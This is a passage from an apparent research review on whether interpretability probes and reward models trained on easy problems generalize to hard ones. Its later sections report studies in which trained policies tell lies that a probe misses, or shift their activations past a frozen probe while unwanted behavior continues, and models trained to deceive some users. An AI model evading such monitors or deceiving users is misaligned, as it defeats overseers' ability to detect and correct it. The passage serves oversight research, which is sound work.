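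Most of these neurons followed a simple rule, which Nikankin and colleagues call a heuristic. One was active on subtraction problems with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to remainders, digit patterns or two equal operands. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule. The model's answer is the number that gets the most combined support from the active neurons.

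Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on the problems that heuristic covered, and had less effect on other problems. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a general algorithm nor a memorized table of answers.

An invented example shows how such rules can fail on larger numbers. Suppose a model has learned to add two numbers from 0 to 99. One set of neurons responds to the approximate size of the sum and adds one point to every possible answer in the matching group of ten. Another set adds one point to every possible answer with the correct last digit. The highest group is 190 to 199, and its neuron is active whenever the sum is at least 190. The correct answer always scores highest in training, where no sum exceeds 198.

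| Problem | Numbers supported by size | Last digit supported | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 + 45 | 60 to 69 | 8 | 68 | 68 |
| 99 + 99 | 190 to 199 | 8 | 198 | 198 |
| 123 + 145 | 190 to 199 | 8 | 198 | 268 |

For 123 + 145, the number 198 gets two points and the correct answer, 268, gets one. Exactly the same neurons are active as for 99 + 99, where they gave the right answer. An interchange intervention would also succeed, because copying the last digit from 12 + 15 changes the answer to 197 in both problems. A researcher would learn more by examining what the size neuron responds to and which numbers it supports. If she saw that it stays active for every larger sum but supports nothing above 199, she could predict the failure without labels for large sums.

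Nikankin and colleagues mostly used operands from 0 to 300, so they didn't test this kind of extrapolation. They compared 50 problems that Llama solved with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. Checking whether the usual kinds of neurons were active would therefore not have identified the errors. The models treated numbers of up to three digits as single tokens, and models that tokenize each digit separately may calculate differently.

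### Two ways to sort a list

Other studies look inside small transformers trained on short inputs and test which of them work on longer ones. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026), two-layer transformers all learned to sort lists of 16 different numbers with perfect accuracy. When the experimenters removed the second attention layer, some networks still sorted perfectly, while the accuracy of the others fell to about zero.

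Only the networks that needed both attention layers sorted much longer lists almost perfectly. Random starting weights determined which kind a network became. In one setting, 26% of networks used both layers. Making the second layer's starting weights slightly larger raised this to 100%, and doing the same for the first layer lowered it to zero.

Gatmiry and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how close together the numbers are. With 16 numbers chosen from 1 to 128, the average gap between neighbors in sorted order is about 8. With 64 numbers it is about 2, and with all 128 every gap is 1. Networks that relied on one attention layer had trouble distinguishing close numbers and failed even on short lists of consecutive numbers. Such lists are so rare in random training data that the networks' measured accuracy was still perfect. A researcher could find this weakness using only short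 lists if she thought to include consecutive numbers.

In the networks that used both layers, the first layer mostly handled small gaps and the second handled large ones. For gaps in between, the first layer seemed to give the second an upper limit on where to look for the next number. At ordinary gaps, the second layer attended to the correct number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first.

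The result reversed when the task was to find the smallest number in a list. Here, networks that used one attention layer did better on long lists. Those that used both had trouble when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists grow. They were better at handling duplicates, which can also overwhelm attention. If the minimum has attention score $a_1$ and each of $n$ copies of the next number has score $a_2$, the minimum receives more total attention only if

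$$a_1 - a_2 > \log n.$$

A score difference of 5 is enough for up to 148 copies but not for 149, even though the network computes the scores the same way in both cases.

The effect of removing a layer, measured only on short lists, thus split the networks into two groups that differed in accuracy on long lists. But without answers for long lists, a researcher wouldn't have known which group to trust. Choosing the group with the simpler mechanism would have been right for finding the minimum but wrong for sorting.

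### Predicting accuracy on longer sequences

In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested several internal measurements as predictors in looped transformers, a type of recurrent network. In the main tasks, a network read a list of rearrangements of a few objects and, at each position in the list, output their combined effect so far.

Networks that learned these tasks solved the list from beginning to end, extending the solved part by a roughly constant number of positions per step. Zhang and colleagues call the edge of the solved part the *frontier*. When they altered the state at one position, the damage spread only to later positions, and positions the frontier had already passed were unaffected by changes earlier in the list. The frontier therefore probably reflects the computation itself, not just the point at which answers become readable.

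They trained 16 networks on each of three tasks and took all the measurements on sequences of up to 32 items. The table shows the rank correlations between these measurements and accuracy on sequences of 64 and 128 items. Frontier completion is how much of a 32-item sequence the network has solved after its usual number of steps.

| Measurement on short sequences | Four objects | Five objects | Parity of bits |
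|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier completion | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Similarity of successive states | −0.02 | −0.77 | 0.01 |
| Path independence | 0.31 | −0.66 | 0.21 |

Frontier completion was a good predictor, but it requires answers for the short sequences and is close to ordinary accuracy on the longest of them. With five objects, most networks trained from scratch never learned the task properly, so a researcher could have ruled them out by testing them on short sequences. It is harder to choose among networks that all do perfectly on short inputs. In a separate set of 64 such networks, accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0% to 100%, and no measure of similarity between successive steps correlated with it more strongly than 0.32. Once a network has settled, its further steps look alike regardless of how it reached its answer.

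The weak results for path independence don't necessarily contradict Anil and colleagues, who included larger problems when they calculated their scores, whereas Zhang and colleagues used only short sequences. A path-independence score may be informative about the inputs used to calculate it, but less useful for predicting behavior on inputs the network hasn't processed yet. The networks also differed in design. Anil and colleagues mostly used convolutional networks, which combine information from nearby positions, while attention can draw on any position.

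How far a mechanism extends depends on the network's design. Zhang and colleagues trained four looped transformers on 32-bit prefix sums, and all four were perfect at that length. Two failed completely at 64 bits. The other two scored 100% and 96% at 128 bits, then 0% at 256, so even a correct procedure that worked at four times the training length could fail at eight times. After the same training, the convolutional network of Bansal and colleagues solved 512-bit strings.

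The frontier was more useful for deciding how long to run a network. If it advances two positions per step on short sequences, a sequence of 64 items should need about 32 steps. Stopping at the predicted step gave nearly the same accuracy as using the correct answers to choose the best step.

Some studies have found more recognizable structure in networks that generalize. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) studied cases where the ability to handle long inputs transferred from one task to another, and found that transfer was usually better when the attention patterns on the two tasks were more similar. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) reports that small transformers with perfect length generalization had learned all-or-nothing attention and layers that act as lookup tables. Gatmiry and colleagues also cite Xinting Huang and others (2026), who recovered short, readable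 programs from transformers that generalized to longer inputs. Such a program could help establish the fourth premise, because someone could check whether it is correct at every length.

### Problems without a known procedure

These diagnoses all depended on knowing what a correct procedure would do. Researchers could recognize loops as the weakness of dead-end filling because they knew what counts as a solution to a maze. They could also calculate how the gaps between numbers shrink as a list grows. No such procedure exists for research proofs, so nobody can calculate which kinds of errors will become more common as the proofs get harder.

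Problems can also be hard for reasons other than size. *DART* (2026), which trains recurrent networks to learn algorithms, notes that a problem can become harder because its statement contains less information. A short proof may be hard because it needs an idea that appears in none of the school exercises, and running the same procedure for longer wouldn't supply that idea.

The measurements also may not apply to a reward model made from an ordinary language model. Path independence describes what happens when a network repeats the same block of layers indefinitely. Such a reward model passes each input through a fixed series of different layers, so it has no final state of this kind to compare.

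## Inside reward models and fine-tuned policies

Because fine-tuning a reward model or a policy can change every layer, a researcher who wants to know whether the method works the same way on hard items first has to find out what the training changed. Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, describes a reward model's score as a weighted sum over circuits,

$$R(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, a_i(x) + \epsilon(x),$$

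where $a_i(x)$ measures how active circuit $i$ is on input $x$, $w_i$ is its weight in the score, and $\epsilon(x)$ is everything else.

Fine-tuning may reuse a circuit that the language model already had and connect it to the score. If so, the original training shaped that circuit, and this training covered a wide range of text and probably some hard problems. A researcher can study how the circuit responds to research proofs in the model before fine-tuning.

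It may also change the weights of several existing circuits, and the easy items can't determine how to divide the weight between circuits that always agree on them. Suppose one circuit measures validity and another tidiness, and both equal 1 for every good school solution and −1 for every bad one. Three reward models that weight validity and tidiness at 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and 0 and 1 would then give the same training scores. A tidy research proof with a gap has validity −1 and tidiness 1, so the three models would score it −1, 0 and 1.

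If fine-tuning builds a new circuit, only the easy problems shaped it, and the training did not determine how it responds to a research proof.

Liu hypothesizes that reward models process rare inputs with separate circuits, which are unreliable because they get little training. The paper proposes an upper bound on the error for rare inputs, with one term proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of rare training examples. A method trained only on easy problems has no labeled hard ones, so for hard problems $N$ is 0 and the bound sets no limit. This position paper reports no experiments and gives no proof of the bound.

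### What fine-tuning changes

Most of the evidence suggests that fine-tuning mainly reuses or reweights mechanisms the model already has. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) summarizes two early studies. Jain and others (2024) fine-tuned models on simple synthetic tasks and found that this made only a small change on top of the models' existing capabilities. Prakash and others (2024) found that the same components track which entity has which attribute before and after fine-tuning, but do so more strongly afterward. In a partial exception, Nguyen and others (2026) found that how a model computes refusals depends on the training method, and that some methods produce a distinct refusal mechanism.

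Tsatsos trained probes on four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters to separate unsafe requests ("How can I kill a person?") from safe ones that use the same alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). Tsatsos then applied the probes, unchanged, to two successors of each model, a chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on 800,000 samples curated with DeepSeek-R1. The direction that separates unsafe from safe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on these requests and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a second set of prompts.

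If the only change were a rotation by an angle $\theta$, the probe would keep a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation between the two classes, which is 0.82 to 0.86 in the reasoning models. The probes actually kept 0.88 to 0.98. As with the plain cosine between truth directions, the change looks larger when measured by the angle than by the scores. The probes also kept their faults, flagging 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that merely sounded harmful in the second set.

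The type of training also matters. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that models trained only by reinforcement learning had activations almost identical to the base model's. Their cosine similarities were at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the reasoning models above. Small changes can still matter, since Lugoloobi and Russell found that reinforcement learning altered how well probes could read difficulty.

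Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked whether fine-tuning changes what a model represents or how it turns that representation into an answer. In one test, on negated statements about geography, probes separated true from false almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly, and fine-tuning fixed this. On plain facts, fine-tuning made little difference to the answers of two models examined closely. Their sensitivity $d'$, which is 0 for guessing and rises as the answers separate true from false better, went from 1.37 to 1.60 in one and from 1.78 to 1.74 in the other.

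In a second test, models had to say whether a human or an AI had written a German text. Fine-tuning on example dialogues made two models' answers worse. Laubrock copied activations between the versions of each model from before and after fine-tuning. At layer 16 of 32, copying the activations for the text had no effect, while copying those for the question and answer cue that followed the text transferred the whole difference between the versions. In the lower layers of one model, however, the activations for the text carried part of the difference.

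Fine-tuning had also changed earlier layers. When Laubrock combined the first 8 layers of one fine-tuned model with the last 24 layers of its base model, the result lacked the base model's ability to tell the texts apart. Someone who examined only a reward model's scalar head, or the few layers below it, could miss a change like this.

Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labeled newspaper texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook texts but became systematically backward on chat messages. On the chats, the answers followed a probe fitted to news texts in the base model. If this holds more widely, a developer could fit a probe to the easy items in the base model and run it on unlabeled hard items to see how a fine-tuned policy is likely to treat them.

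Neither Tsatsos nor Laubrock divides the main results by difficulty. Negated statements come closest to a harder version of a task, but people can label them as easily as plain ones. A more relevant experiment would fine-tune a reward model on school solutions, then apply the base model's probe to it separately on school solutions and on competition problems with hidden labels. This would test whether fine-tuning had shifted the direction more for the competition problems.

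### What reward models learn to prefer

Even when training reuses an existing feature, that feature may not be the one the developers intended. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* with 69 pairs of datasets. They fine-tuned a reward model on one dataset in each pair and tested whether it chose the better of two responses in the other. In six pairs, the training items were easy and the test items were hard. These pairs covered general instructions, science questions, mathematics, code, ranking puzzles and Raven's matrices (pattern puzzles). They defined difficulty by how many English-speaking people could evaluate the task, which is closer to what matters for oversight than a count of reasoning steps.

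Training on easy items transferred moderately well to harder ones. After training on easy pattern puzzles, a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 75% on much harder ones, where guessing gives 50%. Other pairs of training and test sets showed that the same kind of training hadn't taught the model to judge whether a response follows instructions. For instance, a model trained on ordinary instructions preferred blatantly disobedient responses when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying.

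Clymer and colleagues compared the reward model with a rule that picks whichever response the original language model assigns higher probability. The reward model agreed with this rule on 70% of test examples but was right on only 66%. The researchers suggest that training teaches reward models to rely on features that are common in internet text, but they consider their evidence weak.

They then tested methods that read the model's activations directly. The best was Mass Mean Shift, a difference-in-means method. The measure of success was

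$$\text{DE} = \frac{S - Z}{T},$$

where $S$ is accuracy on the test dataset after training on the other dataset, $Z$ is the accuracy of picking the likelier response, and $T$ is the accuracy the model can reach when it trains on the test task itself. With accuracies of 70%, 60% and 90%, for example, the score is 11%.

| Shifts | Mass Mean Shift | Standard fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 15 difficult shifts chosen as a benchmark | 12% | 4% |
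| Shifts designed to expose unintended preferences | 14% | 9% |
| "Extreme" shifts, including easy to hard | 7% | 7% |

Both methods scored far below the benchmark's maximum of about 48%. Mass Mean Shift was close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15 shifts, and the benchmark somewhat favors it, because Clymer and colleagues chose those shifts partly because standard fine-tuning did badly on them. On the group that contains the easy-to-hard pairs, reading the activations gave no average advantage. The benefit was in avoiding unintended preferences, which is useful for oversight but isn't evidence that internal methods work better on hard problems.

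Later research has studied separate parts of this problem. Some researchers working on truth directions have examined when a probe finds something general. Sun and colleagues showed that evaluators trained on easy problems can usefully rank solutions to harder ones. Others have begun to look for the features that reward models respond to.

### A process reward model and reasoning models

A process reward model scores a solution one step at a time. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) used one, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, to guide seven other models. At each step, the generating model proposed five continuations, the reward model scored them, and the highest-scoring one became part of the solution. Four of the seven were standard mathematics models, and three were reasoning models, which write out a long exploration, including doubts and rechecks, before answering.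 The table shows accuracy in percent without and with guidance.

| Model writing the solutions | OlympiadBench | MATH500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwenMath2.5-7B (standard) | 30 → 36.4 | 66 → 68.8 | 24 → 25.1 |
| Mathstral-7B (standard) | 17 → 24.6 | 40 → 54.6 | 11 → 16.2 |
| NuminaMath-7B (standard) | 19 → 21.6 | 43 → 52.2 | 10 → 14.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B (standard) | 11 → 18.8 | 36 → 48.0 | 11 → 19.5 |
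| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 51 → 48.4 | 74 → 72.8 | 34 → 29.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (reasoning) | 47 → 46.1 | 72 → 70.0 | 15 → 14.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 24 → 41.5 | 54 → 49.4 | 15 → 14.0 |

Dontsov and colleagues report relative gains of up to 75% for the standard models and losses of up to 14% for the reasoning models. They write that guidance consistently fails to help reasoning models, but they also report that DeepSeek-R1-Llama's accuracy on OlympiadBench rose from 24% to 41.5%, a relative gain of 73% that they don't explain.

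All seven models worked on the same problems, so the shift here is in which model wrote the solutions. The results still allow a rough comparison by difficulty, because every model scored lower on OlympiadBench than on MATH500. Guidance raised the standard models' accuracy by an average of 6 points on OlympiadBench (32% of their starting accuracy) and 10 points on MATH500 (21%). So the reward model remained useful on harder problems when a standard model wrote the solutions. In practice, the two shifts may occur together, because hard problems often call for longer and more exploratory solutions.

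Dontsov and colleagues hypothesize that the reward model responds to the style of reasoning models' solutions and not to the mathematics. To test this, they collected 12,000 steps from each model and fitted a linear probe at every layer of the reward model to predict its final score. On steps from standard models, the probes explained almost none of the variation in scores in early layers and improved only from about the middle of the network. On steps from reasoning models, they explained more than 60% from the second layer onward.

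A network has done little processing by its second layer, so some fairly superficial property of the reasoning models' steps must predict their scores. The reward model may not use that property itself. For example, steps that only restate the problem may be easy to recognize and almost always correct, in which case even a careful grader's scores would be predictable from an early layer. Reasoning models also write many steps per solution, so their 12,000 steps probably came from fewer solutions. If steps from the same solution ended up in both the training and test data, the probes could have scored well by recognizing the solution. A classifier given only the text, like the one Garg recommends for truth probes, would show how much of the score is predictable from wording and layout. Because these probes predict the reward model's own score, they can't show whether that score was right.

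The second method was a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a long list of numbers $y_i$, nearly all of them zero, and reconstructs the activation from them:

$$x \approx \sum_i y_i\, d_i.$$

Each $y_i$ is the strength of one feature and $d_i$ is its direction. Researchers hope that single features are easier to interpret than single activation entries. Dontsov and colleagues trained a 32,768-feature autoencoder on each of the 28 layers, then searched layer 15 for features that were much more active on solutions by reasoning models. Of the 50 they found, 10 responded to mathematical content and 40 to whitespace, special characters, punctuation and similar formatting.

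The 80% figure is not direct evidence that the reward model relies on style, although the study presents it that way. The study chose features that were active on one kind of text and didn't measure their effect on the score. If a linear head with weights $w$ read this layer directly, feature $i$, with activation $y_i$ and direction $d_i$, would contribute $y_i\, w^{\top} d_i$ to the score. A very active feature would contribute nothing if its direction were at right angles to $w$. Two sets of solutions that differ in formatting will produce formatting features in almost any network that reads them, including a reward model that ignores formatting when it grades. Since the head reads the last layer, not layer 15, testing whether these features affect the score requires changing them and measuring the score, which the study didn't do.

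The hypothesis is plausible, and the early-layer probes give it some support, but the autoencoder result adds little. One informative test would be to rewrite the reasoning models' solutions in the standard format without changing the mathematics. Another would be to remove the 40 formatting features from the reward model's activations and check whether its guidance improves.

### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

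In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) developed SHIFT, a method for this kind of correction. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The labels therefore fitted profession and gender equally well, and the classifier relied mostly on gender.

The experimenters used sparse autoencoders to find the features with the largest effect on the classifier's output. A human judge read the text that activated each feature and decided whether the feature was relevant to profession. Removing the irrelevant features made the classifier much more accurate on biographies in which gender and profession were uncorrelated. The correction required no labels for these biographies, although the experimenters needed some to measure the improvement.

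A reward model trained on easy problems needs something close to this. In the example with validity and tidiness, a person who recognizes the tidiness circuit can set its weight to zero.

SHIFT would be more difficult to use on hard items because someone has to tell the intended feature from the unintended one, and "valid" is much harder to distinguish from "valid according to a teacher" than profession is from gender. Showing that person unlabeled research proofs would help only if she could tell which of the two features a proof should activate.

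The features also have to cover what the model uses on hard items. A search limited to school solutions would miss any circuit that stays inactive on them, so the researcher would also have to rank features by their effect on the scores of research proofs, which requires no labels. She should also check that the autoencoder reconstructs activations for research proofs about as accurately as those for school solutions. At layer 15 of Dontsov and colleagues' reward model, the autoencoder captured 73% of the variation, so inspecting its features would not reveal the other 27%.

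Removing a bad feature helps only if a good one remains. A classifier without its gender features can still use words about teaching or patients, but a reward model without its tidiness features may have nothing left that distinguishes a valid research proof from an invalid one.

### Training a policy against a probe

Developers may want to use a probe during training as well as to inspect a finished model. If a probe that detects lies influences which answers get a high reward, the policy could become more honest, or it could learn to lie in ways the probe misses.

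In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organization FAR.AI tested a cautious version of this idea. A linear probe on the original model's middle layer flagged suspicious responses. A simulated expert judged the flagged responses, and a simulated cheap labeler, who was usually fooled by lies the probe had missed, judged the rest. The researchers trained a reward model on these preferences, then used it to train the policy. Undetected lies beat truthful responses about 73% of the time, while flagged lies did so about 12% of the time. The policy therefore still had an incentive to tell lies that the probe missed.

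With the probe's threshold set to catch 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of responses in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 14% in a 405-billion-parameter one. Part of this trend is due to larger models starting out less deceptive. Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept the policy close to its starting point and used the probe only to label data, never as a direct penalty.

They calculated these rates by running the trained policy's responses through the original model and applying the probe there. As a check, they trained a second probe on the policy's own activations and found about the same rates in models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. This shows that the trained policy still represents the difference between its truthful and deceptive responses in a linearly readable form. Neither measurement applied the first probe to the trained policy's activations, so the results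 don't show whether that probe would work there.

A frozen probe fails when the policy trains directly against its score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that the policy's activations moved to the safe side of the probe's boundary while the unwanted behavior continued. Refitting the probe repeatedly during training did improve the behavior, and a new probe could still detect the property afterward. But refitting requires labels, and for a probe trained on easy problems, those labels would again come only from easy problems.

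A probe can also fail because the policy's task differs from the probe's training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues applied probes trained on other datasets, including one of 612 simple factual statements, to a task in which an assistant has a reason to hide something from the user. They set every threshold to catch 90% of the lies in that task. In Llama, the probe trained on the task itself then flagged 0.3% of truthful responses, while the probe trained on simple facts flagged 14%. In Qwen models, probes trained on a dataset about lying under pressure flagged between 43% and 67% of truthful responses. Even these results depend on thresholds set with known lies from the new task, which a developer wouldn't have for hard items.

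Researchers can correct some of the drift from training without using labels. According to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes lose accuracy as a model continues to train. A linear map plus a constant shift, fitted to activations from the same inputs before and after the training, restored their accuracy in all nine cases tested. Rotation alone recovered about half of the loss. Because fitting the map requires only activations, a researcher could fit it on research proofs as well as school solutions. If it fitted the proofs much worse, that would suggest that training had changed their activations in a different way. At best, the correction returns the probe to its earlier accuracy on the proofs, which is unknown without labels.

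## Probes that stay steady and track the wrong thing

Even if a probe works in exactly the same way at every level of difficulty, it can be wrong on hard items for any of these reasons:

- It reads a feature that usually goes with truth, such as an expert's agreement, and the two come apart.
- It reads what the model believes, and the belief is false.
- The question has no correct answer, and the probe gives one anyway.

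The human simulator is an example of the first failure. Each failure takes different evidence to expose, and some of that evidence can come from easy items.

### Number comparisons and school mathematics

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets meant to provoke failures. They trained a probe on easy statements that one number is larger than another, then applied it to harder tasks. They compared it with unsupervised methods, which use unlabeled hard items. These included CCS, probes based on the directions along which contrast pairs vary most (PCA), and *bootstrapped prompting*, in which the model labels some examples and then sees its own labels in the next prompt.

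Canavan and colleagues read activations from the layer where CCS did best on the GSM8K math problems. This gave the probe an advantage that a real user would lack, because finding that layer requires the answers. The training data was also unusually simple. Garg found that a classifier given only the text does almost perfectly on number comparisons.

In the main test, Llama 3.1 8B was given a correct and an incorrect solution to each GSM8K problem, and each method had to identify the correct one. Canavan and colleagues then added a feature that favored or marked one of the two solutions at random, so it didn't indicate which was correct.

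| Added feature | How it appeared | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The prompt said that a professor had given one solution's answer | A drop of more than 10 points |
| Punctuation | One solution had extra exclamation points, question marks and periods | Within 5 points |
| Tense | One solution was in the past or future tense | Within 2 points |

They suggest that a feature lowers accuracy more when it is more salient, meaning it stands out more in the model's activations. They inferred salience from the drops in accuracy and didn't measure it separately.

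The easy-trained probe failed more clearly on two datasets of real comments. One contained political statements labeled for both factual accuracy and political leaning. With a prompt about accuracy, every method except the ensembles of PCA probes gave answers that matched political leaning better than accuracy. The other contained comments from news sites. With a prompt about whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

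An 8-billion-parameter model may not contain the facts needed to judge whether many of the political statements are accurate. If so, its activations carry only a weak signal for truth, and a probe that responds even slightly to political leaning will mostly track that leaning. Hard items will probably pose the same problem.

### When nearly all the examples are safe

Developers often want to detect rare failures, so most of their unlabeled examples will be of one kind. This imbalance should harm CCS and PCA probes. To train them, researchers follow each statement once with "yes" and once with "no", then subtract each group's average activation from the activations in that group. If every statement is false, every "yes" version is wrong and every "no" version is right, so this step also removes the average difference between right and wrong.

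The GSM8K results only partly matched this argument. CCS and PCA probes did much worse when all the training solutions were correct, but when all were incorrect, they did as well as with a balanced set, or better.

An easy-trained probe avoids the problem because it doesn't learn from the hard examples. Canavan and colleagues tested it on sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. Its AUROC was 0.87 in Llama 3.1 70B and 0.67 in the 8-billion-parameter model. No other method exceeded 0.75 in either model when 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe. In the smaller model, CCS did better than the easy-trained probe, reaching 0.75 with a balanced training set.

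The 0.87 is the study's strongest result for easy-to-hard transfer, but the probe may have gained part of that score by detecting a weaker model's style rather than malice. That model had written at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones.

### Two labels that agree on every training item

The features in Canavan and colleagues' mathematics test had no connection with truth. A feature that agrees with truth on every training item is a more difficult case. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, created such a case with a simple game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter, and the letters for 0 and 1 change on every trial, so the bit can't be inferred from the letter alone.

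On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. Fitting a probe to one is therefore identical to fitting it to the other. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. On rival trials the two labels are always opposite, so the same probe's scores must satisfy

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{true bit}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed answer}} = 1.$$

The table shows how well probes at the last layer ranked new rival trials by the true bit. Every model answered allies truthfully at least 99.6% of the time.

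| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe fitted on ally trials | Probe fitted on ally and rival trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B, reward-trained (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Llama 8B, reward-trained with different settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, reward-trained | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 14B, instructed to deceive rivals | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |

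The last column shows that the bit was still readable, so the 0.006 doesn't mean that Gemma had stopped representing the truth. The probe fitted on ally trials detected the prescribed answer almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.994.

The two Llama models started from the same weights and both always told allies the truth, yet their ally-trained probes behaved very differently on rival trials. The second model had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. Success on the ally trials did not predict this difference. As with quirky models, the probe's behavior also depended on the layer. In the models where the probe ended up backward, an ally-trained probe at some earlier layer still ranked rival trials perfectly.

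The probes in the last column were trained with labels for rival trials and on about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. They might also be reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. To check this, Jayabahu made the model work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive, a probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and was perfect by layer 24, whereas a bit stated in the prompt was readable by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying, but the model deceived rivals on only 54.5% of these trials. Three attempts to train a model with rewards to play this version failed. The clearest result is therefore about a fact the model was given, but hard problems require it to work something out.

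### A frozen probe and a refitted one

Jayabahu also compared frozen and refitted probes on 14 rewordings of the instruction to deceive, using the same Llama 8B weights throughout. Refitting meant training a new probe on ally trials with the new wording, which is all a user without labels for rival trials could do. On rival trials, the refitted probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while those of a single probe trained on a reference wording and then frozen ranged from 0.875 to 1.000.

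On one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both were perfect on ally trials. The activations therefore still carried the truth under the new wording. The refitted probe scored low because several directions fit the labels, and refitting picked a different one from the frozen probe's.

Freezing a probe isn't always safer than refitting it. A probe was fitted on both kinds of trial in a task where the prompt stated the bit. When one model had to work the bit out instead, that probe scored as low as 0.282, while a probe refitted on the new task reached 1.000.

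### What steering can and can't distinguish

Jayabahu then added multiples of each direction to the activations on rival trials and counted truthful answers. At layer 32 of an instructed Gemma model, on trials where the true bit was 1, adding the ally-trained direction moved the share of truthful answers between 16% and 93%. Adding the direction fitted on both kinds of trial, which predicted the truth better, moved it only between 37% and 52%.

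These tests don't show what either direction represents in the model. In a Qwen model that had to work out the bit, steering along the ally-trained direction raised truthful answers from 53% to 69% when the bit was 1 and lowered them from 19% to 11% when it was 0. A push toward answering "1" on every trial would have this effect, but so might a push on a feature the model uses to represent the bit.

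Deleting a direction was also inconclusive. The model's behavior stayed the same, but a new probe could still read the bit perfectly from what was left, so the deletion hadn't removed the information.

Steering ally trials as well could help, if the change comes before the model combines the bit with the user's role. Changing a variable for the true bit from 0 to 1 should change the answer to an ally from 0 to 1 and the answer to a rival from 1 to 0. Making the same change to a variable for the planned answer should push both answers toward 1.

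### Easy items on which truth and a correlate disagree

The most direct way to check whether a probe tracks a correlate instead of the truth is to build items where the two differ. If the correlate is the professor's opinion, these could be school problems where the professor is wrong. Any teacher can label them, and a probe that tracks the professor's opinion will get them wrong.

Such items rule out only the correlates that someone has thought of, and the reporters of Christiano and colleagues show how a better simulator can survive each new set. Passing is also weaker evidence about hard items than it seems. Suppose a probe's score is

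$$s = t + 0.6\,e,$$

where $t$ is the model's truth signal and $e$ is 1 if the professor agrees with a statement and −1 if not. On easy items, $t$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. If the professor rejects a true statement, the score is $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$, which is still positive, so the probe passes every test of this kind. On hard items the model is less sure, and $t$ is only 0.4 or −0.4. The same true statement now scores $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$, and the probe sides with the professor.

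The probe's weights and the two features are the same in both cases. A researcher could get some warning from the size of the scores on the easy items as well as their sign. If the professor's disagreement lowers a score from 1.6 to 0.4, the probe depends heavily on the professor even though it still classifies the statement correctly. She can also change the professor's opinion on a hard item and see how far the score moves, which requires no label.

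### When the model's belief is false

Testing whether a probe tracks truth or the model's belief requires items where people know the answer and the model believes something else. Jayabahu cites Lu (2026), who used such items to study whether probes track correctness or the model's own judgment. Lu found that a probe's success on new datasets doesn't by itself show that it tracks correctness.

But this requires knowing what the model believes, which its answers may not reveal. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested two methods of reading beliefs from activations: Azaria and Mitchell's supervised classifier and the unsupervised method CCS. According to a shorter version, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, the tests used LLaMA 30b, and both methods failed to generalize "in very basic ways".

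Negation is a basic change of this kind, and it reversed some of Poulis and colleagues' probes. According to Jayabahu's summary, Bürger and others (2024) found that adding negated statements to the training data separates the general truth direction from the one that depends on negation.

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that, even if language models have beliefs, these methods are unlikely to find them for conceptual reasons. CCS illustrates the difficulty. For a statement followed by "yes" and by "no", it trains the probe's two probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ to minimize

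$$\bigl(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\bigr)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

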